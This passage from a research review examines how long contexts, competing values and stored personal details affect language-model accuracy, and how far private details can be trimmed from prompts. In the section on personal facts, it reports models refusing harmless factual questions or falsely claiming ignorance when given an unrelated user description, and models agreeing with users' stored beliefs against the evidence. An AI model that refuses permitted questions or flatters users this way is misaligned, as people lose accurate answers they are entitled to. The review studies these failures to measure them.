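where *p*₀ is the probability the model gives to the right code when nothing surrounds the evidence, and *p* is the probability it gives in the longer prompt. The logarithm is natural, so a loss of 1 means that the probability has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.004 with neutral numbers and 4.76 with competing sentences. In the first case the right code kept more than 99% of its probability, and in the second it kept less than 1%.

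Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a second code for the river, which appeared by chance because the nouns are drawn at random. Across the five models, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher in prompts of up to 2,000 tokens with no such sentence, but fell to between 25% and 52% in prompts with at least one. Sentences of the same form about other things, such as a code for the mountain, had little effect. When Liu deliberately inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. Longer prompts contained more competing river codes, from an average of 0.8 at 512 tokens to about 50 at 32,000, so a plot of accuracy against length alone would have shown what looks like context rot.

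This is not clearly a weakness of the model, because nothing in the prompt marks 4821 as the river's true code. Once another sentence gives the river a different code in the same words, even a perfect reader has to guess. With *n* rivals, a reader who was certain at first and then split its belief evenly over all the candidates would have a loss of log(*n* + 1), which is 0.69 for one rival and about 3.9 for fifty. Liu's figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B are 1.37 with one rival, at 2,000 tokens, and 4.76 at 32,000 tokens. The model did worse than an ideal guesser, but a large part of its loss at 32,000 tokens arises because the prompt no longer determines the answer.

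Chroma's distractors don't have this problem, because the words "professor", "worst" and "high school" are enough to rule them out. They are better evidence that models confuse texts a person could tell apart, though Liu's design measures the effect more precisely. Liu also cites work on updated facts that falls between these two designs, in which a prompt gives a series of values for the same thing and asks for the latest. The question has a definite answer, yet accuracy declines toward zero as the old values accumulate. An inbox with several years of insurance letters has a similar structure.

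### How attention divides between evidence and filler

Liu's explanation rests on a property of attention. When a model processes a token, each attention head gives every visible token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence were a single token, its share would be

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

where *s* is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over the scores *s*ⱼ of all the other tokens. The exponential function makes high scores count far more than low ones.

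Suppose the evidence has a score of 10 and a thousand filler tokens each have a score of 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000 and exp(0) is 1, the evidence receives 22,000 / 23,000, or about 0.96, of the attention. If two competing tokens also score 10, the denominator rises to about 67,000 and the evidence's share drops to about a third. Without them, it would take about 45,000 filler tokens to reduce the share that much.

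Length alone can also draw attention away from the evidence if there is enough filler. With 32,000 filler tokens and no rivals, the evidence in this example would keep only 0.41 of the attention. If its score were 14 instead of 10, it would keep 0.97. Filler begins to matter when the number of filler tokens approaches exp(*s*), where *s* is the evidence's score, so each extra point of score raises that threshold by a factor of about 2.7. Filler alone would therefore hurt a model that gives the evidence a low score, and a needle worded very differently from the question, like the harder ones in Chroma's test, might well receive one. A rival that the model can partly distinguish from the evidence does less harm than an exact copy. If the two rivals scored 8 while the evidence scored 10, the evidence would keep about three quarters of the attention.

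Liu compared this account with measurements from real models. For each model, Liu averaged the attention to the evidence across the eight heads that attended to it most in the short prompt. This average was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short prompts and between 0.17 and 0.31 among competing sentences. Over 126,473 trials on prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, the logarithm of 1/*a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. The relation was uneven. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 0.35, and below that its loss rose steeply.

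These are only correlations, because Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether the answer changed, as Kukreja and colleagues did when they masked the intrusion heads. The task is also ambiguous. A sensible reader of a prompt with three codes for the river would look at all three, so lower attention to the original sentence may partly reflect the uncertainty rather than cause it. In trials without a rival, where the question had one clear answer, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, although there was little loss to explain.

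### The dispute over masking

Du and colleagues found a loss even when masking left no filler visible, so if neutral text does no harm, their result needs another explanation. Liu repeated their procedure and got the same effect. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B lost between 11 and 18 points with 7,500 or more masked tokens. The disagreement is about what the masking does to the model.

Models use position numbers to represent word order. If researchers mask 30,000 tokens but keep the original numbering, the evidence might end at position 200 and the question begin at position 30,200, with nothing visible between them. Ordinary training text never has such gaps, so the model may fail because the gap is unfamiliar. The drop in performance would then be a side effect of the masking and provide little evidence about the effect of length.

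To test whether masking isolates the effect of length, Liu ran the retrieval task with the same neutral filler, once visible and once masked. The masked version was far harder, although it should have been at least as easy if masking isolated length, because the model had less to read. Similarly, in Du and colleagues' own results on HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only about 19 with visible blank space of the same length.

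| Text around the evidence | Retrieval, up to 32,000 tokens | MMLU, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | not reported | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Blank space, visible | not tested | 36.0% |
| Competing sentences | 11–21% | not tested |

The table shows Liu's accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The retrieval figures for neutral text are from 32,000 tokens, and those for competing sentences are from 8,000 to 32,000. The blank-space result raises doubts about another of Du and colleagues' controls. They chose blank space because it carries little information, but it lowered this model's accuracy by 23 points, while ordinary neutral text lowered it by less than two. Thousands of consecutive spaces are presumably about as rare in training data as a numbered gap.

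The objection does not apply to all of the earlier study's results. Du and colleagues' first condition used visible essays, ordinary prose containing no rival answers to an arithmetic problem, and the two open models still lost a good deal of accuracy. Liu has no comparable test. In Liu's retrieval task, a model only has to copy out a four-digit number, and the only reasoning test with visible neutral text, on MMLU, stopped at 4,096 tokens. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

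The other limit is model size. Apart from the 7-billion-parameter model in the MMLU replication, every model Liu tested had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the neutral-text result at 32,000 tokens comes only from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The effect of masking varied by model and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The evidence that added length alone does little harm is therefore fairly strong for looking up a fact, which even a very small model managed, but weak for tasks in which the model must combine several facts. Most agent tasks involve both. Finding the clinic's phone number is a lookup, while choosing a slot that fits around four other appointments is closer to Du and colleagues' problems.

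### Whether the effects last in stronger models

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to effect size by model release date and called the claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

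The claim that models have difficulty finding facts in the middle of a long context no longer holds, so *Lost in the Middle* is now mainly of historical interest. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) helps explain why results on position had been so inconsistent. Small sets of questions could hide or exaggerate an ordering effect. In a more realistic setting, where a search step chose the documents and sometimes chose badly, their order and number still affected the answers, by amounts that depended on search quality and the model.

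Although the claim about position has expired, length and competing content may still affect performance. The models Chroma tested in 2025 showed no notable effect of position in the needle test, but their performance still declined with length. An "expired" verdict applies to the overall trend, and Queen and Zou note that the effect of position can remain strong in individual models. Some harder abilities have also improved less. Models had less trouble than before, but still some, with questions that require linking two facts and with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation, both of which are common in agents' work.

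Earlier models leaked private details when they summarized meetings, but newer ones largely do not. This weakens one argument for trimming, that a model will reveal whatever it has read. Exposure to the provider is unchanged, because the model still has to receive the transcript.

Long collections of similar documents still caused errors in open-weight models in 2026. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 of these models on documents that a program generated from a database of invented facts, so that every answer could be checked automatically. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 all 11 models that could take that much text fabricated more than 10%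 of the time.

Accuracy across all questions also fell. GLM 4.5 went from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to about 87% at 128,000, and Qwen3 Coder 480B from about 90% at 32,000 to 71% at 200,000. It is unclear from Roig's results how much of this drop is due to length. The documents come from templates, so a larger collection contains more records that resemble the one in question, and questions that require counting or adding across documents may have more documents to cover. This is also typical of offices, though, where the extra documents in a folder of invoices are mostly other invoices. Roig also found that the choice of model made more difference than anything else in the study, with 72 percentage points between the best and the worst. A developer who only wants accuracy may gain more from switching models than from trimming, though switching does not reduce what the provider sees.

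Tests used to compare long-context models also tend to combine length with competing content. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a public leaderboard from Stanford, includes a task called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model has to return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. A falling score on such a test shows that a model struggles with conversations that are both long and repetitive, but it does not measure the effect of each additional token or the loss to expect when the added text is a user's unrelated email.

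### What this means for removing private text

These experiments mostly suggest that removing private text won't change accuracy if the text is neutral with respect to the task. For example, the title of an oncology appointment is only a few tokens long and doesn't compete with any answer on the clinic's form, so deleting it should make no difference. The prediction is less certain for neutral text in bulk. Du and colleagues' essay results suggest that removing 30,000 tokens of old mail could noticeably help an agent that runs on a small local model and has to reason over its context. Blank filler of that length lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by zero to seven points.

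An expired insurance number, by contrast, gives a second value for the very field being filled in, like a second code for the river. Liu's results suggest that a family member's number, clearly labelled with that person's name, would do much less harm, even though it looks the same and is just as private. Chroma's distractor results call for some caution here, since the models confused a professor's advice with a classmate's. Whether a detail is private is separate from whether it resembles the answer, so a trimmer that looks only for sensitive details would treat both numbers alike.

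Removing a competing value also requires knowing which value is correct. Suppose the agent's mailbox contains two insurance numbers, and the model picks the current one with probability *m* when it sees both. A trimmer that deletes one of them keeps the current one with probability *t*. If the model always uses the remaining number, trimming makes a correct booking more likely only when *t* is greater than *m*. A trimmer that uses the dates on the letters and is right 95% of the time would raise the success rate of a model that is right 70% of the time by 25 percentage points. It would lower the success rate of a model that is right 98% of the time by three points, unless it kept both numbers whenever it was unsure.

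## Experiments with personal details stored about the user

The distractors so far were mostly impersonal, but an assistant that remembers its user also adds irrelevant private details to the context, such as a diagnosis or an occupation. If these details make answers worse, leaving them out would improve both privacy and performance. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by asking models the same questions with and without facts about the user. Irrelevant personal facts clearly change what models write, but they much less consistently lower accuracy on questions with a definite answer.

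### How stored details reach the prompt

Commercial assistants turn past conversations into short statements about the user, such as "The user is vegetarian." *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as extracting these statements during a conversation and Claude as extracting them at the end of a session. When a new conversation starts, the assistant usually puts all of them into the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. The model can therefore receive the user's diet and medical history along with a question about tax.

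Other systems convert the question and each memory into vectors and insert only the memories whose vectors are most similar to the question's. This doesn't reliably keep irrelevant details out. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieved memories even when nothing stored about the user was relevant, and that models then gave those memories too much attention.

### Personal facts in questions with a definite answer

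*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put a one-line description of the person asking before factual questions whose answers don't depend on who asks. Some descriptions matched the question. Others, such as one of an aspiring shipbroker who wants to learn about maritime trade, were drawn at random from a collection of 200,000. The table shows percentage accuracy on PubMedQA (biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe) and GPQA (expert-level science questions).

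| Model | PubMedQA, no description | PubMedQA, unrelated | PubMedQA, on-topic | GPQA, no description | GPQA, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 18.1 | 47.6 | 31.2 | 27.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 48.2 | 36.9 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 44.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 46.3 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama 4 | 49.4 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
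| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 | 60.4 |

Unrelated descriptions lowered accuracy on PubMedQA in all six models, by 3 to 22 points. None of the changes on GPQA was statistically significant. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, but no other model lost more than about a point.

Many of the errors were refusals. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the description changed whether the answer was correct, and in 868 of them the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. When one model was told that the user was a skilled safecracker and asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, it replied that it could not help with illegal activities. This failure differs from subtracting the small kiwis, and developers can reduce it without removing any text. On SimpleQA,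 a set of short factual questions, unrelated descriptions changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22% in relative terms. A system prompt telling the model to answer questions objectively reduced the change to 0.3%. The accuracies in the table already include that instruction.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when given personal details. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, added profiles with ten attributes, including physical and mental health, to questions from GSM8K, MMLU and CSQA, a test of common sense. Accuracy fell by at most 4.3% in the models they tested this way, which included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The profiles could have a much larger effect on what the models mentioned. On a separate set of questions, a judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no needless reference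 to the profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 without a profile and 12 with one, while GPT-5.4 mini still scored 97 with one.

The largest losses come from personal histories that resemble the question. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) matched 500 users' chat histories with factual questions on similar topics that the histories could not answer. When software retrieved parts of the history and added them to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 8.8% of the test questions correctly, and two Qwen2.5 models answered 30% and 40%. Adding more of the history lowered accuracy further. The researchers then trained a detector to recognize, from a model's internal state, when the history was distorting a factual answer. When the detector found distortion, they replaced that state with the one the model would have had without the history. All three models then scored about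 81%.

That gain probably overstates what trimming would achieve in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", so some errors may come from following that instruction. The repair also lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points on questions about the user, which do require the history, because the detector sometimes removed the history's influence when the model needed it.

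In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of relevant and irrelevant user preferences. They added a relevant preference, such as a wish for concise answers, to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. Depending on the model, 5% to 26% of the answers became wrong. This overstates the net loss in accuracy because it excludes questions that went from wrong to right. In all but one model, adding irrelevant preferences as well made little difference to this rate. However, the models then followed the relevant preference less often. Deleting the irrelevant preferences would therefore probably have made the answers suit the user better without making many more of them correct.

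### Remembered preferences that an answer should ignore

Most requests people make to an assistant have no single correct answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify when a remembered preference applies to such a request. In the paper's main example, a user asks for audio to help them fall asleep. The system retrieves a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm because the request and the preference both concern music, and the model recommends fast tracks.

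Irrational personalization means using a stored preference in a way that doesn't fit what the user wants from the current request. It includes limiting an answer to the user's known tastes when general suggestions would also be suitable, and mixing personalized and general suggestions when the user wanted only one kind.

To build the cases, the researchers wrote 20 everyday scenarios, had GPT-4.1 expand them to 100, and generated short requests for each. For each request, they chose a label and then generated a preference to match it. "Ignore" means the preference is irrelevant, "support" means it should inform part of the answer, and "dominate" means it should determine the answer. This produced 8,255 cases. People then checked a sample, which left a test set of 953. Harder versions combine several preferences, such as three to eight that are all irrelevant.

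Feng and colleagues report a gap of 40% to 90% between models and people, measured as a share of the human score. The gap compares people with the best of four models on requests with several preferences. People judged 93% of the individual preferences correctly and the best model judged 56%, which is about 40% fewer. People judged every preference in a case correctly 73% of the time and the best models did so 6% of the time, or about 92% less often. The gap was smaller when there was only one preference to judge, with people correct 95% of the time and the best model 66%.

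The models mainly struggled to ignore irrelevant preferences. When a single preference was irrelevant, people recognized this 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, scored lowest, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers also had a judge model rate written answers, because a wrong label on a multiple-choice test doesn't prove that the preference would make a written answer worse. They found that overuse of preferences was common and neglect of them rare. They did not compare these answers with ones written after the irrelevant preferences were deleted. Deletion would prevent the sleep mistake, since a model can't misapply a preference it never reads. But the trimmer would first have to recognize that the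 preference is irrelevant, which these models did badly.

### Reasoning that shifts without becoming wrong

Stored facts may also affect an answer less visibly, by changing the reasons a model gives. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 422 questions that call for weighing trade-offs and whose answers should not depend on who is asking. For example, a model asked about a workplace dispute should not switch from discussing legal risk to offering emotional reassurance because a stored profile describes the user as young or disabled.

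For each question, the researchers first recorded the model's reasoning with no stored facts, then again with one fact about the user placed before the question. Another model labelled each step of the reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, which fall under four headings: social, practical, protective and personal. This turns an argument into a sequence of labels, and the drift between two sequences is

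drift = (smallest number of mismatches when the sequences are aligned in order) / (length of the longer sequence)

Suppose a model reasons in three steps, about safety, cost and fairness. If adding the stored fact changes the steps to feelings, cost and fairness, the drift is one third. The alignment can match one step to several, so repeating a step does not increase the drift. Another measure, which accounts for how often each label appears, ranked the conditions almost identically.

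To measure the drift that appears even when nothing meaningful has changed, Fang and colleagues added filler words, blank space or punctuation to the question. These edits did not raise drift significantly. Adding major life events such as bereavement or job loss raised it by 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% in Qwen3-4B.

The main test covered four models (Qwen3-4B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1) and ten categories of attribute, including age, gender, occupation, education, appearance and disability. Every category produced more drift than the noise baseline in every model. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.35 to 0.49 for the other two. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.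 Transgender status and disability, which many users would want to keep private, were among the attributes with the strongest effects.

These questions have no single right answer, and an argument from fairness can be as sound as one from safety, so drift is not necessarily error. Fang and colleagues also report that human raters found answers less helpful and more distracted when the prompt contained stored attributes, which is better evidence of harm than the drift. The noise baseline doesn't include a meaningful but impersonal statement, such as the sentence about computers that lowered the score of "Berlin", so the drift may not be specific to personal facts. A trimmer that deleted the attribute would remove the drift either way.

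### Memories that improve answers

Personal details help when the answer depends on the person. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict the decisions of fictional characters. Adding a character's profile to memories of the character's past raised Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy from 64.9% to 77.7%. All 16 models tested with different memories did better with the right character's memories than with another character's. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that personal details help most on questions about who the user is or which rules apply to them.

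In *PrefDisco* (2025), giving models the user's preferences lowered average accuracy from 65.2% to 61.8%. Accuracy fell on mathematics and science questions but rose on questions about social situations.

Missing memories can hurt performance more than irrelevant ones. On *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how well agents remember their work with a user, models answered 78.7% to 96.3% of questions correctly when given the right memories. When they had to record and retrieve memories themselves, open-weight models averaged 47.7% and proprietary models 57.4%. Much of the problem was in recording, where open-weight models captured only about 15% of what they should have.

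### Leaving out the memories a task doesn't need

Pulipaka and colleagues directly tested removing memories. Their benchmark contains requests where a memory from another part of the user's life might distort the answer, requests where a stored belief might make the model agree with the user against the evidence, and requests that need a memory. They compared inserting every memory with inserting only those whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. The strictest threshold cut distorted answers from 50% to 0% and undue agreement from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. When a model chose the memories instead, distorted answers fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%, but undue agreement hardly changed.

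The high starting rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memory and request that made models fail, and counted a model as failing if any one of three replies was bad. Memories swapped in at random from other cases caused one-twelfth to one-half as many failures. The trade-off is more informative, because the same filters produced both the gains and the losses.

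Some of the benefit is available even when the model still reads every stored detail. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the same memories by area of life instead of listing them together, which reduced distorted answers by 8.8% on average and kept the memories useful. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether the profile and retrieved memories were necessary, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding needless personal references rose from 16 to 91.

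The best evidence from real use suggests that people may not miss much of what an assistant forgets. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary companion with 40 people for four months and randomly varied how much of their past conversations it received in each session. The model answered 19.7% of test questions about past conversations correctly with only a summary, compared with 70.1% with the full history. Users were about equally satisfied with both, although the full history used 22 times as many input tokens. The user or the companion referred to a shared memory only about once in 73 user messages. Users tended to be more satisfied when they mentioned a shared memory and the companion responded with the right one, so a summary that dropped those details could still disappoint them.

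Leaving out unneeded memories can therefore make answers fit the request better, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. Both benefits depend on a trimmer that can tell which memories are needed. These experiments tested chat assistants or single questions, not agents that act through tools. Neither RPEval nor DriftLens measured exposure, such as how many private details reached each recipient. Many of RPEval's memories are everyday preferences, so removing them would do little for privacy. When the provider stores the memories, leaving one out of a prompt does not hide it from the provider.

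## Measuring the least a prompt must disclose

The memory experiments added personal facts to a question and measured what changed. Zhou and colleagues instead took messages that already contained private details and searched for the most heavily trimmed version of each that still got an answer at least as good. This measures how much can be trimmed without making the answer worse. For most models, they could delete the large majority of the details.

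### Maximizing privacy without a worse answer

Let *x* be a message containing *n* private details. The trimmer chooses an action for each detail, and *a* is the list of those choices. The trimmed message is τ(*x*; *a*), *F* is the model that answers it, and *R* is the software that puts the original details back into the answer. The problem is then to

maximize Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(*R*(*F*(τ(*x*; *a*)); *a*)) ≥ γ

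where Priv measures privacy, Util measures the usefulness of the restored answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. Because the details go back in before anyone judges the answer, a letter that begins "Dear [NAME1]" loses nothing.

In this formulation, no gain in privacy can make up for a worse answer. Some earlier methods instead look for a compromise between privacy and usefulness, and others fix a privacy budget and keep the answer as good as that budget allows.

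Ordering the three actions from retain to abstract to redact is enough to compare two versions of a message that differ in one detail, but not to decide whether hiding an employer and keeping a diagnosis is more private than the reverse. To rank such versions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on 4,840 pairs labelled by OpenAI's o3. Its choices matched people's on 71% of 150 test pairs, and on 89% of the 73 pairs where at least four in five annotators agreed. Annotators were more divided on the other 77, so judgments of which version is "most private" are partly subjective.

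The usefulness test depends on the task. A multiple-choice question passes if the model answers the trimmed version correctly in five separate runs. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o passes the restored answer if it covers all the key points in the answer to the full message. The researchers checked 150 of these verdicts against the judgments of five annotators each. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about 94% of the time when they were unanimous, but only about 69% of the time across all answer pairs with at least a three-to-two majority.

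### The search on a short message

Suppose a parent writes, "My son is 9, is in fourth grade and has dyslexia. Suggest a novel he could read on his own." The private details are the boy's age, grade and diagnosis.

The search first looks for details it cannot change. It redacts and abstracts each one in turn while leaving the other two as they are. If the diagnosis becomes a placeholder, the model recommends ordinary novels. If it becomes "a learning difficulty", the reply leaves out editions designed for dyslexic readers. Both attempts fail, so the search freezes the diagnosis and will always retain it. Redacting the age causes no trouble, because the school year indicates what the boy can read, and redacting the school year causes none because the age does the same. (A detail that passed when abstracted but not when redacted would enter the next stage in its abstract form.)

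The second stage begins with the most private version still allowed. Each time a version fails, the search creates new versions that relax one detail by one step, from redacted to abstract or from abstract to retained. It then tries whichever untested version the comparison model ranks as most private. With plausible outcomes, the search might go like this:

| Attempt | Age | School year | Diagnosis | Answer |
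|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | redacted | redacted | "dyslexia" | Fails: the model has to guess the reading level |
| 2 | redacted | "in elementary school" | "dyslexia" | Fails: the novel suits a six-year-old |
| 3 | "under 12" | redacted | "dyslexia" | Fails: the same problem |
| 4 | "under 12" | "in elementary school" | "dyslexia" | Fails: the same problem |
| 5 | redacted | "in fourth grade" | "dyslexia" | Passes |

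The search stops at the first version that passes, after trying five of the nine possible versions. The parent would disclose the school year and the diagnosis but not the age.

Testing each detail separately would have given the wrong result here, because either the age or the school year can be removed from the message, but not both. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) likewise concludes that the value of a sensitive detail depends on what the user wants and which other details are present. In the example from Zhou and colleagues' slides, a group flying from Houston wants an itinerary for San Francisco and Yosemite. The version that passes names Yosemite, describes San Francisco and Houston only in general terms, and omits California and both travel dates.

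### How much the models could do without

The researchers ran this search on 533 prompts. The open-ended ones were 176 messages from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, each message with at least three kinds of private detail. The closed-ended ones were 108 medical exam questions from MedQA and 110 legal questions from CaseHOLD. The table gives the percentages of private details that the search redacted and retained in the final version. The search abstracted the rest.

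| Model | Redacted, open-ended | Redacted, closed-ended | Retained, open-ended | Retained, closed-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 97.1 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6 | 91.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 79.5 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 75.3 | 96.4 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
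| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4 | 75.0 | 22.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 69.7 | 56.2 |

Abstraction was the best choice for only 1% to 17% of details, depending on the model and the kind of task. Details that a message didn't need in full could usually be left out entirely.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models need less of the user's information. GPT-5 needed far less than the smallest Qwen model, but the models between them follow this pattern less consistently. Exaone Deep, a reasoning model from LG, needed more details than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet on closed-ended tasks.

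The smallest model's result may also be due to lucky guesses. The researchers selected the closed-ended questions by running every model five times at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly identical each time. A lucky guess would therefore usually have been right all five times. Any change of wording could then make the guess wrong, even if the model had never used the deleted detail.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) found a similar pattern in prompts without personal data. The researchers repeatedly deleted pieces of a worked example and kept each deletion only if the model still produced the same logical formulas. Across six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could delete 65.3% of the characters on average. They could delete the most for the two largest models (79% and 86%), but less for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model than for an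 8-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models seem to need less of the example, though the model family also matters.

#### Which details the answers needed

Locations and times were the hardest to remove. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the ShareGPT results, the search run for GPT-5 redacted 94% of names and 96% of affiliations, such as employers and schools, but only 78% of times and 69% of locations. This makes sense for requests such as trip plans, but it is less encouraging for agents, since bookings and calendars consist largely of locations and times.

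The models also agreed fairly well about which details could be removed. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on ShareGPT, the overlap was 0.85, measured as the number of details that both models' searches redacted divided by the number that either redacted. Because both searches redacted about four details in five, picking details independently would have given an overlap of about 0.69. A list of safe redactions for one strong model would therefore be a reasonable starting point for another. Agreement about which details to abstract was much lower, at 0.26 for the same pair.

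#### The medical questions

On MedQA, GPT-5 still chose the right answer after the search had redacted 95% of the 743 health details in the questions, such as patients' symptoms and medical conditions. A doctor would struggle to make a diagnosis without the symptoms, so something else in the prompt must have been enough for GPT-5 to answer.

The models may have inferred the answers from the answer options and the remaining text. The questions may also have been in the models' training data, as Zhou and colleagues note. Their selection rule makes both explanations more likely, because it kept only questions that even a half-billion-parameter model answered correctly. A patient describing new symptoms to an assistant offers no answer options, and the description is not in any training set. The closed-ended results are therefore weak evidence of how much medical information such a patient could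 leave out. The open-ended results are a better guide, but they include few health details. On ShareGPT, the search for GPT-5 redacted 43 of the 49.

### Attempts to recover the removed details

Deleting a detail does little for privacy if the rest of the message reveals it. Zhou and colleagues gave the trimmed messages to Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked them to guess what each placeholder or vague phrase had replaced. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of redacted details and 5.6% to 14.9% of abstracted ones, which are easier to guess because the vague phrase gives a clue.

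A second attack, a request for all details of a given type, such as every name, was run on both the full and the trimmed messages. On WildChat, trimming cut the success rate from 90.3% to zero for names, from 89.8% to 2.2% for locations, and from 85.4% to 8.0% for occupations. GPT-5 did no better on messages trimmed for its own use, recovering 2.0% of the redacted details on ShareGPT and 0.3% on MedQA.

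These rates probably understate what a reader could infer. The attackers had to produce the original wording, so "female" would presumably count as a miss if the message had said "woman". On MedQA, the attackers identified the patient's gender only 12% of the time after trimming, although their average confidence was 84%. Random guessing between two options should score much higher than 12%, which suggests the scoring rejected many guesses that were correct in substance.

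The attackers also had only the message. A model provider may hold the user's account details and earlier conversations, and the provider can tell even from a perfect redaction that the message contained, say, health information. The attacks show that trimming removes most of what a stranger could read directly from one message, but not that the user is anonymous to the company that receives it.

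### Models asked to predict the minimum

The search works by trial and error, but a practical trimmer would have to decide before the main model answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could predict the right treatment in one attempt. Each model received a message, a list of the private details in it and the proposed replacements, and chose to redact, abstract or retain each detail. The smallest Qwen model could not follow the required format, which left eight models.

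The models mostly disclosed too much. Even when GPT-5 was predicting what it would need itself, it redacted 13.8% of the details on ShareGPT, while the search redacted 82.9%. On WildChat the figures were 12.5% and 89.7%. GPT-5 usually replaced a detail with something vaguer when it could have deleted it, and it kept 30.5% of the ShareGPT details unchanged. GPT-4.1 made 96% of them vaguer and redacted almost none. The Claude models more often left details unchanged.

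More capable models were not clearly better at this. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, redacted about half of the open-ended details, far more than GPT-5. This figure alone doesn't show that it chose the right ones.

The researchers suspected that the models were cautious because they were instructed to prefer stronger protection "only if quality is unchanged". When the researchers removed that clause, three models still mostly chose abstraction, which they took as evidence that the tendency comes from the models. Their figures support this for ShareGPT, where GPT-5's redaction rate rose only to 18.9%. But on MedQA it rose from 54.6% to 82.8%, so the instructions clearly mattered there, and other wordings might have a larger effect.

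Not every case of "oversharing" is a mistake, though the errors on ordinary messages are harder to excuse. Claude Sonnet 4 retained 85% of the health details in the MedQA questions, which counted as unnecessary disclosure in the experiment because the models could pick the right option without them. But keeping the symptoms in a medical question is sensible if the trimmer doesn't know that the main model can answer without them.

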